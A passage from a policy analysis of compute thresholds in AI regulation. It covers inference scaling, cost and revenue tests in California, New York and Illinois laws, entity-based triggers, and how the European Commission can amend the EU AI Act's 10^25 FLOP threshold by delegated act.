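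Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens, for models from every half-year he examined. On most of his tests, though, the number of tokens at which scores peak has risen over time. He also notes that his data come from single runs and don't show the effect of making many attempts and keeping the best. That technique has the widest range on checkable tasks, so his results provide little evidence about the cases in which Ord's example is most plausible. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposes an international agreement built on compute thresholds, but he publishes his methods and acknowledges how thin the data are.

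Ord's own evidence that there is no ceiling is also imperfect. He cites a chart of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, where o3 used up to 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. The o3 results range from 76% to 88%, while o1-mini and o1-preview scored between about 8% and 13%. But o3 was also trained differently, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to inference.

Caputo considers how the structure of the industry would change if pre-training reached a limit, which he calls the pretraining frontier. The leading companies would need fewer new chips for training, prices would fall, and more companies could reach the frontier and compete with different methods. A regulator who had relied on watching a handful of large companies would then have to watch many. He thinks the existing rules would keep working if pre-training resumed its growth or AI progress stalled altogether.

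Ord and Caputo both doubt that regulators can keep relying on training compute alone, but they expect inference scaling to affect the industry differently. Ord thinks it might leave more room for smaller companies, while Caputo thinks its continued success would preserve the advantage of companies with a lot of compute. Caputo worries about a crowded frontier, which depends on pre-training slowing down. Ord's concern is that a user can amplify a model below the threshold, which is possible whether or not larger models keep appearing. Caputo would count inference compute as well as training compute, while Ord would rely more on testing and on companies disclosing what their systems can do.

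Reasoning at inference time has a limited effect on a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models, because those models gain from it too and the ranking changes little. It is a serious problem for a threshold tied to a particular dangerous ability, which a legislator would have to set lower, perhaps by one order of magnitude for ordinary reasoning and by up to three for tasks whose answers are easy to check. These reductions would be in addition to those made for better algorithms.

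### Large training runs behind the best reasoning models

Those who disagree with the pessimists usually reply that the best reasoning models still start from very large training runs. Transformer reported that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said in 2025 that "pre-training isn't dead". GPT-5 was a counterexample at the time, because its training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. However, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* adds that GPT-5's development probably took more compute in total than GPT-4.5's once experiments are included.

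The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the reply. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute score higher at any given inference budget, so a developer who wants the best result needs both training and inference compute. The forum post *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that one 2026 training run, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly also for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That would be 2.6 times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list of known models, and would mean that the apparent slowdown in the largest runs since mid-2025 is partly a result of secrecy. Neither company has confirmed this outside estimate.

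A training-compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP probably still covers the leading reasoning models. That doesn't address the models one tier down, whose users can make up part of the difference in capability by using more compute at inference.

### Why a model has no fixed inference compute

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but its inference compute can vary each time it runs. The developer sets a default, the customer picks a reasoning effort, and the software around the model controls how many attempts it makes and how many agents it starts. All of these can change at any time after release. Researchers also find better ways to use long reasoning, so the largest useful inference budget may rise while the model's parameters stay the same.

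The main obstacle to including inference in a threshold is that inference depends on how a model is used. Ord explains in the Forethought version of his analysis that including it would change a threshold from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses of objects. A developer could not know before release whether its model would exceed such a threshold, because that would depend on its customers.

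Ansari's September 2026 survey found that no existing regime attaches duties to inference compute, though it compares only three instruments: the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's non-statutory code. Including California's and New York's laws would not change the result, because their definitions also depend on training. The laws he examined regulate the trained model and place obligations on its developer. Extending those obligations to individual requests would bring in cloud providers, software companies and users, and raise privacy questions that counting the compute used in a training run does not.

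Ord is right that the EU's threshold ignores inference, but calling the whole regime "silent" on it is a little too strong given the duties the threshold triggers. He notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires developers to account for inference compute. Inference therefore has no effect on whether a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, but it should affect how the provider assesses a model that is.

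### Adding inference to the measure

The most direct remedy is a single number that combines both kinds of compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a weighted sum of logarithms, which they call straightforward but imperfect:

C_OOM = a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf)

C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are unspecified weights. Ord's rule corresponds to setting a to 1 and b to 0.7. With those weights, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10^14 FLOP per answer scores 24 + 9.8 = 33.8. If it uses 10^18 FLOP per answer, it scores 36.6, almost the same as the 36.8 of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP that uses 10^14 per answer.

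The formula helps compare two known set-ups, but a legislator would struggle to use it. The right weights differ between tasks, from about 0.5 where cutting training compute a thousandfold takes a million times more inference compute, to 0.7 or more on science questions. The formula also sets no limit on how far inference can make up for training, so a tiny model that runs for long enough counts as equal to any frontier model. But in Ruiloba Portilla's data, the lines of equal performance are L-shaped, so beyond some point no amount of one kind of compute makes up for a lack of the other.

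A threshold that includes inference must specify which inference to count. Adding up all the computation a model performs over its lifetime would measure its popularity. A chatbot that gives a billion ordinary answers a day would score far higher than the same model answering a thousand queries with far more computation each, although the second use gets much more ability out of each query. Counting computation per answer avoids this problem, but the law would have to specify whose answers to count and at what setting. The developer's highest advertised setting would be easy to verify, but customers could easily exceed that amount of computation by running the model repeatedly on the same problem.

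Ord mentions a simpler change that keeps the measure tied to training. A law could cover all models pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, plus those above a lower figure, such as 10^24, that were post-trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would have covered DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss-120b, but not gpt-oss-20b. Ord worries that it would make the threshold less clear. A bigger difficulty is that reasoning training has become standard for capable models, so in practice the rule would lower the threshold to 10^24 for most of them. MIRI's proposed agreement takes a related approach, with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

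### Testing at high inference budgets

A regulator can leave the threshold alone and make sure that the tests behind it reflect what a determined user could do. Ord argues that measuring a model's first response, with no reasoning, is not enough if people could run it with much more computation. A sensible test would run the model with several amounts of computation, include repeated attempts and select among the results, and look for the point where scores stop rising. This would show how ability changes with computation, which is more useful to a regulator than a single score.

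Short questions are fairly cheap to run, even with a large inference budget. At $9 an answer, running all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions at 10,000 times the normal budget would cost about $1,800. Tasks in which agents work for hours would cost far more, so evaluators would have to choose a few.

The harder problem is that a test reflects only the methods available when it is run. If someone later finds a way to use ten times as many tokens productively, the old curve will not extend far enough. Providers would therefore need to repeat the tests after release, at least when the cost of inference falls sharply or a new technique appears. The regulator must also know which models to test. For models above the threshold, testing is the best of the remedies because it measures what a combined formula can only estimate. It does not help with models below the threshold unless the law also lets capability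 tests bring a model within its scope.

### Duties tied to large-scale use

Caputo proposes counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure would watch for customers whose inference passed some level above the compute used to train the model, and would report those customers to the regulator unless they were trusted or authorised. He acknowledges that this is more intrusive than counting training runs, because someone has to learn what the computation is for, and that dangerous uses might not take enough compute to stand out.

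The second objection looks decisive for misuse by small groups. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the trigger would be at least another 10^24 FLOP of inference, or about $5 million at the prices used above. A thousand of the $9 answers would cost about $9,000, less than 1/500 of that amount. The reporting rule would mostly flag large, ordinary businesses. It could still serve a different purpose, because a model that runs at enormous scale can do more damage when it fails, whatever its ability on a single question. That is a good reason to ask for incident reports from large deployments, but it has little to do with repairing a threshold meant to measure capability.

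Most of the records needed for such duties already exist. Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon meter tokens for each request and can count reasoning tokens separately from the visible answer. A regulator could ask providers to flag single tasks with unusually high token budgets, which would target dangerous uses more closely than a total per customer. However, users could avoid being flagged by splitting the work among accounts, and many flagged tasks would be legitimate mathematics and programming.

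Governments might also look for heavy inference by monitoring hardware. Monitoring systems can currently distinguish training from inference by their patterns of computation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this may become harder as their methods converge. It finds that no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute exists yet.

All of these duties work only if someone other than the user runs the model. Ansari bases his ratings on commercial providers and treats models on private hardware as a gap in coverage. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it for as long as they like, and regulators can't measure how much compute they use. For those models, the last dependable time to account for inference compute is before the developer publishes the weights.

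## Choosing an update rule: scheduled review, relative threshold or cost index

Better algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning keep changing what a given amount of training compute can produce, so a law with a compute threshold needs a way to update it. A regulator can review the threshold on fixed dates, or have a permanent expert staff adjust it when they see a reason. A formula can also move it automatically, for example by tying it to the largest known training run. American legislators have mostly added dollar conditions instead, based on what the training cost or how much the developer earns.

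| Design | Speed | Predictability for developers | Openness to manipulation | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review on fixed dates | Up to six or twelve months late | High between reviews | Companies can time training runs and announcements | Moderate, at intervals |
| Permanent expert body | Potentially weeks | Low | Companies can disclose selectively at any time | High, all year |
| Relative threshold | Immediate | Low, because it depends on rivals | One announcement can move it | Low, apart from checking the largest runs |
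| Training-cost test | Automatic | Fairly high | Developers choose the price and efficiency assumptions | Moderate |
| Revenue test | Automatic, up to a year late | High | Companies can restructure | Low |
| Research-spending test | Automatic | High | Companies can restructure or reclassify spending | Moderate |

### Reviews on fixed dates

Erben and colleagues suggest that the authority enforcing the AI Act review the threshold twice a year with help from technical experts. It would count the models above the threshold, examine recent models' gains in ability and weigh new evidence on algorithmic efficiency.

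The interval between reviews determines how far the threshold drifts. If the largest training runs grow four- to five-fold a year, they double in about six months, and Erben and colleagues would build that doubling into each new threshold. Suppose the regulator wants a threshold at a tenth of the largest run. With two reviews a year, it would set the threshold at about a fifth of the largest run, and growth would bring that down to about a tenth by the next review. With one review a year, it would have to start at 40% to 50%, and for the first few months the law would cover only the very largest models. The largest known runs have grown more slowly than that since mid-2025, so a threshold that allowed for doubling would have been too high, but the next review could have corrected it.

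A training run takes two to six months by the study's estimate, so a developer may start under one threshold and finish under another. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding projected ranges for future thresholds. Companies can also exploit fixed review dates. A developer that expects the threshold to rise in July can hold a model back until August, and any company can choose what to reveal before a review and when.

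Fixed dates also have a legal argument in their favor. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on how California should define the models it regulates, discusses two worries about letting agencies update definitions. An agency with broad discretion might extend its powers far beyond what legislators intended, and a state agency might lack the knowledge to do the job well. The institute recommends requiring predictable reviews with set procedures and consistent timelines. This addresses the first worry better than the second, because an agency can follow a set procedure and still lack staff who understand reinforcement learning.

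### A permanent expert body

In the main text of their study, Erben and colleagues lean towards a different design, continuous assessment by a dedicated regulatory body. Its staff would track the relation between compute and capability year-round, build up expertise that an occasional committee can't, and keep in touch with regulators abroad. The main drawback is uncertainty, because a change in the threshold could suddenly bring a provider under the heavier duties. The body would also need enough staff, and rules that keep it transparent and accountable.

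Developers can try to influence such a body at any time. A leading company could show officials impressive results from a model it has no plans to release, hoping they will lower the threshold and burden its smaller rivals. Erben and colleagues see a risk of strategic disclosure under all three designs they compare, so that risk is a poor reason to choose one over another. A regulator can limit the problem by requiring every large developer to report compute figures in the same form, instead of relying on what companies volunteer.

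The study's two recommendations are compatible. Its summary describes reviews twice a year together with ongoing assessment by a body like the EU's AI Office, which could call an extra review when something important happens. Experts would watch the field continuously, but the threshold would normally change only on known dates. This seems the best of the arrangements that rely on judgement, because algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly and so require continuous monitoring, while developers mainly need a stable threshold. Erben and colleagues also mention emergency adjustments and a minimum period between changes, which would fit the same arrangement.

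### A threshold tied to the largest training run

A relative threshold needs no committee. In the version that Erben and colleagues describe, it is one order of magnitude below the largest known training run:

threshold = compute of the largest known run ÷ 10

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if that run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP if the unconfirmed estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model is right. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would therefore be subject to the heavier duties under one outside estimate but not the other. A regulator could settle the matter by demanding the figure from the developer, but anyone could then work out the size of the company's largest run by multiplying the published threshold by ten.

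Developers would have difficulty planning under such a rule. A company could start a training run expecting its model to be regulated, then find at the end that a rival's announcement of a larger run has exempted it. The reverse is less of a problem, because the largest known run never gets smaller. But this also means the threshold wouldn't fall when developers use less compute. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a relative threshold would have stayed where the larger model had put it. If the whole industry moved to smaller training runs, the threshold would still be based on an old record.

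Companies could also manipulate the threshold through what they announce. A company with one enormous model and several medium-sized ones could publicise the enormous one, which the law covers anyway, to raise the threshold and exempt the others. It could also keep its largest training run secret so that its competitors remain covered.

The largest training run is an erratic basis for a threshold even without manipulation. Kumar and Manning calculated that the largest model accounted for about 78% of the year's recorded training compute in 2018, 46% in 2020 and 15% in 2022. Their forecast that a relative threshold would capture a stable number of models is a median over many simulated futures, so it gives little indication of how far the threshold might jump in any one year.

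Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend in frontier training compute to make the rule more robust. That would keep a single announcement from determining the threshold, but extending the old trend now gives a threshold above every run that developers have confirmed. A rule based on rank would probably work better. For example, the threshold could equal the training compute of the model that ranks tenth by compute among those released in the past two years. One very large run would then move other models down by only one place, and old records would drop out after two years.

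No version of the relative threshold responds to algorithmic efficiency, so it suits only a law meant to cover the most advanced models.

### Adding a condition in dollars

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. It would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The developer would have had to reasonably assess the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. From 2026, the dollar amounts would have risen or fallen each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100.

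Legislators added the cost condition to SB 1047 to answer a common criticism that the bill would cover far more than frontier models once computation became cheaper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). In the explainer *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's supporters also cited the $100 million figure as a reason why the vast majority of AI start-ups would have few or no new duties.

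New York's original RAISE Act used the same two figures but did not adjust them for inflation, and it defined compute cost more narrowly. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), only the final training run counted, at the average published US cloud computing prices when training began. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers can game rules of this kind, which leave out discarded branches and other parts of development. A cost condition strengthens the incentive to do so, because a developer can escape the law by moving a few million dollars of work out of the final run.

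The act's duties also fell only on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The spending requirement added nothing for ordinary frontier models, since a single one already cost that much. But it further weakened the distillation clause, under which a distilled model could count as a frontier model at just over $5 million. A company whose only frontier model was a $6 million distilled student would have had no duties until it had trained 16 more like it.

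### What 10^26 operations cost

A developer can estimate the cost of a training run from the speed and price of its chips:

cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second in the common 16-bit number format. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 69.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, so the model meets both of SB 1047's conditions.

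If the price falls by 30% over the next year, to $1.40 an hour, the same run will cost about $97 million. A second developer could then train an identical model with the same amount of compute and fall outside the law. Such a fall is realistic. Heim and Koessler put the doubling time for the computation a dollar buys at about 2.1 years, which is equivalent to a price decline of 28% a year and would bring the cost to just under $100 million.

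The next table varies the assumptions. The break-even price is the hourly rate at which 10^26 operations cost $100 million. Rental prices in late 2026 differ between providers and contracts, so the two prices for the newer Nvidia B200 are only illustrations. Nvidia rates that chip at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit format and twice that in 8-bit.

| Chip and efficiency | Useful operations per second | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Break-even price |
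|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 40% utilisation | 4 × 10^14 | $2.00 | $139 million | $1.44 |
| H100, 40%, after a 30% price fall | 4 × 10^14 | $1.40 | $97 million | $1.44 |
| H100, 20% utilisation | 2 × 10^14 | $2.00 | $278 million | $0.72 |
| H100, 60% utilisation | 6 × 10^14 | $2.00 | $93 million | $2.16 |
| B200, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 9 × 10^14 | $4.00 | $123 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 16-bit, 40%, cheaper rental | 9 × 10^14 | $3.00 | $93 million | $3.24 |
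| B200, 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 1.8 × 10^15 | $4.00 | $62 million | $6.48 |

The cost of a run depends on efficiency as much as on price. The same run costs three times as much at 20% utilisation as at 60%. A joint test can therefore cover an inefficient developer and exempt an efficient one that performed the same number of operations, even though the efficient developer is more likely to have the better model.

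The estimates also differ because analysts make different assumptions. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million in 2024, half the figure in the example. They used a slightly lower price, but most of the gap arises because their figure implies more useful work per chip, about 7 × 10^14 operations a second. A developer could have defended either estimate as reasonable, but only the higher one would have brought its model under SB 1047.

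On the newer chips, a run of exactly 10^26 operations could fall above or below the cost threshold. A developer that trains in 8-bit format at 40% utilisation would be exempt at any rental price below $6.48 an hour. But 8-bit training often has lower utilisation. DeepSeek reached only about 17% when it trained V3, and at that rate a run on B200s would be exempt only below about $2.75 an hour. Rental prices can also rise when chips are scarce, which would put some models back under a joint test even though their capabilities hadn't changed.

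### Indexing to inflation or to the price of computation

Because a model had to meet both conditions, the stricter one decided the outcome:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 operations and (dollar limit ÷ price per operation)

At the prices in the example, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the compute condition is stricter. Once prices fall far enough, the dollar condition becomes stricter and the effective threshold starts to rise.

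Adjusting the dollar limit for inflation makes the amount of computation that fits under it grow faster. Consumer prices usually rise while the price of computation falls, so the limit rises as each dollar buys more. An index of computing prices would instead lower the limit as computation became cheaper. The table compares the two adjustments, assuming inflation of 3% a year and computing prices that fall by 30% a year.

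| Years after the start | Limit indexed to inflation | Operations it buys | Limit indexed to computing prices | Operations it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | $100 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 1 | $103 million | 1.06 × 10^26 | $70 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 2 | $106 million | 1.56 × 10^26 | $49 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 3 | $109 million | 2.3 × 10^26 | $34 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
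| 5 | $116 million | 5 × 10^26 | $17 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |

If the dollar limit were indexed to inflation, after five years the law would cover only training runs about as large as Grok 4's or larger. If it were indexed to the price of computing, it would always buy the same number of operations, making it a second compute threshold. Because this would be below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, it would never have any effect. A legislator who wants to hold the number of operations constant can write that number in the law.

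An inflation index makes sense if the law aims to spare companies with little money, because $100 million remains roughly the same burden from year to year. If the law is meant to cover a fixed level of capability, the index makes exempt models grow more capable even faster than they would under a fixed threshold. In the example, the effective threshold rises by about 47% a year once the dollar condition takes over. If algorithmic efficiency also grows 3- to 10-fold a year, the combined effect on exempt models is equivalent to multiplying their compute by 4 to 15 each year. If the law is meant to follow the frontier, the index is still too slow, because 47% is well below the historical growth of the largest runs and the number of covered models would probably keep increasing.

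Under SB 1047, the dollar threshold also would have prevented a regulator from lowering the effective compute threshold below what $100 million buys, though the regulator could have raised it. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027 but not the dollar threshold. If the agency had lowered the compute figure to 10^25 because small models had become dangerous, a model of that size would have remained exempt, since such a run costs about $14 million in the example.

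Falling prices would also have affected different conditions in the same bill at different speeds. SB 1047 covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That much computation costs about $42 million in the example, so prices would have had to fall for almost four years before the cost condition excluded a model that met the compute condition. For models trained from scratch, it would have taken one year.

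### Revenue tests

California's next attempt, SB 53, replaced the training-cost test with one based on company size. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers covers the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. The analysis lists the increase from $100 million in an earlier version among the changes made in response to opponents.

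New York then replaced its cost test with the same revenue test. The National Law Review attributes the change to Governor Kathy Hochul's wish to align with California's benchmark. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the change leaves fewer developers with the heaviest duties. On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier AI law that also requires yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law and New York's amended act both take effect on 1 January 2027.

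A revenue test is much easier to apply than a cost test because companies already calculate their revenue, and nobody has to assume a chip price or a level of utilisation. Venture capital firms that invest in small companies also like it. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that thresholds based on training cost or compute are unlikely to protect start-ups. The firm has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic above supports it, at least for compute thresholds, because each year a smaller company can afford 10^26 operations.

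Revenue, however, is a weak indicator of danger. A new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it has sold anything. Another might keep its best model for internal research and earn nothing from it. Counting affiliates' revenue does not necessarily help in such cases. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines an affiliate as a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A cloud company that finances a start-up by taking a minority stake, without gaining control, would not count, however large its revenue.

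Using the previous year's revenue adds a delay, which matters in an industry where companies grow quickly. A developer with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. The test also counts revenue of every kind, so a supermarket chain that trained one sufficiently large model would immediately have the same duties as a leading AI company.

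The gap would be larger if coverage depended on revenue alone. In California, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It is exempt from the safety framework and the reports on risks from internal use, which matter most for a well-funded laboratory without products.

Revenue tests cover more companies over time, unlike cost tests, which cover fewer models. The definitions in California and New York don't adjust for inflation, so with 3% annual inflation the $500 million figure will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. More companies will also pass it as they grow. Because this drift is slow compared with the changes affecting compute thresholds, and adds companies to the law, a legislature could leave a revenue figure unchanged for several years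 without doing much harm.

Anthropic, which would itself be covered, has proposed adding a spending threshold so that rules also cover well-funded companies without revenue. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave example thresholds of annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion. Eleven months later, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommended covering companies that develop models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Counting only AI revenue would leave out the supermarket chain, but AI revenue would be harder to measure for companies that build AI into other products, such as an advertising-funded search engine.

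### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan go further, proposing that a law on frontier AI apply to large developers regardless of which models they have trained. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on a defined kind of AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the delay in the revenue tests.

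Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for what they call an entity-based trigger partly because they expect it to need far fewer changes than a compute threshold. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models they make, and a legislator with no technical training can follow the companies more easily. An entity-based trigger would also make many of the accounting questions about synthetic data, failed runs and distillation irrelevant to whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but that different states would answer them differently and companies would have a reason to pick the methods that kept their models just below the threshold.

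Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't come from any particular model. A company might guard an important algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. They imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. A law that applies to each model separately could fail to cover this danger.

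They compare AI regulation to bank supervision. Drug regulators approve individual products because a medicine takes years to develop and usually doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory. Financial regulators supervise the institution because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI service with hundreds of millions of users is more like a bank, since attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it and the developer keeps changing it.

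Supervising the developer would also avoid the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. A company could report at regular intervals, rather than for each new model, on the capabilities and dangerous tendencies it has found, and again before any decision likely to increase them substantially. This is probably the most practical part of the proposal, because developers now update models so often that requiring a report for each release either produces reports on trivial changes or depends on a disputed definition of a substantial change.

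Ball and Ramakrishnan first consider the objection that a company could evade the rule by dividing its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Courts sometimes hold owners responsible for the acts of a shell company, and bank regulators treat companies under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier. The reply is convincing for companies whose accounts an American regulator can inspect, but less so for foreign developers that release their models on the internet.

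Ball and Ramakrishnan take the second objection more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread widely, a law that covers only the largest developers will miss many of the models that have them. They answer that the biggest companies will still create distinctive risks and need supervision, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. For the risks from everyone else, they admit that they "do not have any very good answer".

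That limits the proposal considerably, because distillation and more efficient training spread abilities in this way. At the prices in the example, all the training compute behind DeepSeek's R1 cost less than $6 million. A company can spend far more than that on experiments, staff and failed attempts and still be well below $1 billion. Exempt models can also be large. A developer that spent $900 million in a year, half of it on one training run, could afford 3.2 × 10^26 operations in that run at the same prices, more than three times the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

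A spending threshold also becomes outdated, even if the list of leading companies is stable. If smaller developers increased their spending as fast as Anthropic and OpenAI have, one that spends about $250 million on research could pass $1 billion within about a year. But an outdated spending threshold is easier to manage than an outdated compute threshold. Because a few developers make most of the large models, even a badly outdated spending threshold would probably cover a few dozen more companies, while an outdated compute threshold covers hundreds more models.

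Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid as a possible intermediate step, in which a developer that trains one model with 10^26 operations becomes subject to rules on its wider conduct. California's SB 53, signed less than three months after their paper appeared, takes roughly this form, because the safety framework it requires has to cover matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased models. Coverage still depends on compute, so the hybrid's threshold would still become outdated.

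Anthropic's 2026 proposal reduces that problem by combining a low compute threshold with a test of company size. Because the size test exempts small companies, the compute threshold can stay at 10^25 as the largest training runs grow, without covering every start-up that can afford a run of that size. The regulator would still have to lower the threshold if smaller models became dangerous, but small developers would remain exempt. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that adding a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

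## Amending the EU threshold by delegated act

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by delegated act, without a new law. A delegated act lets the Commission amend limited parts of an EU law unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. The Commission's explainer *Scope and objectives* describes the Act's framework as "easy and quick to adapt". France asked for the threshold to be updated in January 2025, and almost two years later it is still 10^25.

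### What the Commission has to amend, and when

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty. But the duty has no deadline, and the Commission judges when an update is necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission can choose its own timing where a law sets no date for such measures.

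A deadline for updating the compute threshold would help, though the Commission could still miss it. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems by early February 2026, and Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported that the Commission missed that date. That deadline at least made the delay obvious. The Act sets no such date for updating the threshold, so nobody can say when an update is overdue.

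Article 51(3) names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could make an update necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is mostly a reason to raise it, because it makes large training runs cheaper.

The phrase "state of the art" supports raising the threshold, as does the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. But according to Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, thresholds should also be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A threshold that misses capable small models is a poor predictor, and a higher one would be worse. The Commission could therefore defend a change in either direction, though an increase fits the article's wording better.

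The Commission can use delegated acts to change the compute threshold and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators that help establish whether a model has high-impact capabilities. It could therefore introduce test scores along with a new threshold.

### From draft to effect

The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure, which is the same for all delegated acts under the AI Act. The Commission first consults experts chosen by each member state, who advise but do not vote on the draft. It also normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, and they have three months to object.

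Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act but cannot amend it. If Parliament preferred 5 × 10^25 to a proposed 10^26, it could only reject the act and hope that the Commission proposed a better one. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so France and Germany could not block a change by themselves. Either institution can extend the objection period by three months. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner.

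Parliament and the Council gave the Commission this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use by about the start of November 2028, nine months before the term ends. The power is then extended automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end of the term. Either of them can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation leaves existing delegated acts in force, so the threshold would stay at its current figure until a new law changed it.

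The Act fixes only the length of the objection period. To that, the table adds an assumed three or six months to take a finished draft through consultation, revision, translation and formal adoption. It shows how far the technology would advance over the combined period.

| | Fast | Extended objection period | Slow preparation and extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, revision and adoption | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
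| Objection period | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Growth of the largest training runs, at 4- to 5-fold a year | 2 to 2.2 times | 2.8 to 3.3 times | 4 to 5 times |
| The same, at 2.2-fold a year, the pace of the largest known runs since December 2023 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Fall in the compute needed for a given ability, at 3- to 10-fold a year | 1.7 to 3.2 times | 2.3 to 5.6 times | 3 to 10 times |

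A disputed change would therefore realistically take at least six months. An uncontroversial one might take little more than three if Parliament and the Council both waived their right to object.

If the threshold is meant to follow the largest training runs, the Commission can allow for a six-month delay by setting the new figure twice as high as it otherwise would, as Erben and colleagues suggest for regular reviews. Allowing for the delay is harder if the threshold is tied to a particular ability.

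The Commission could perhaps put several figures in one act, each with its own starting date, to avoid repeating the procedure every year. But Article 51(3) calls for thresholds that reflect the state of the art, and the Commission would have to predict it to write a schedule. Anyone writing one in early 2025 would probably have overestimated how fast the largest known training runs would grow.

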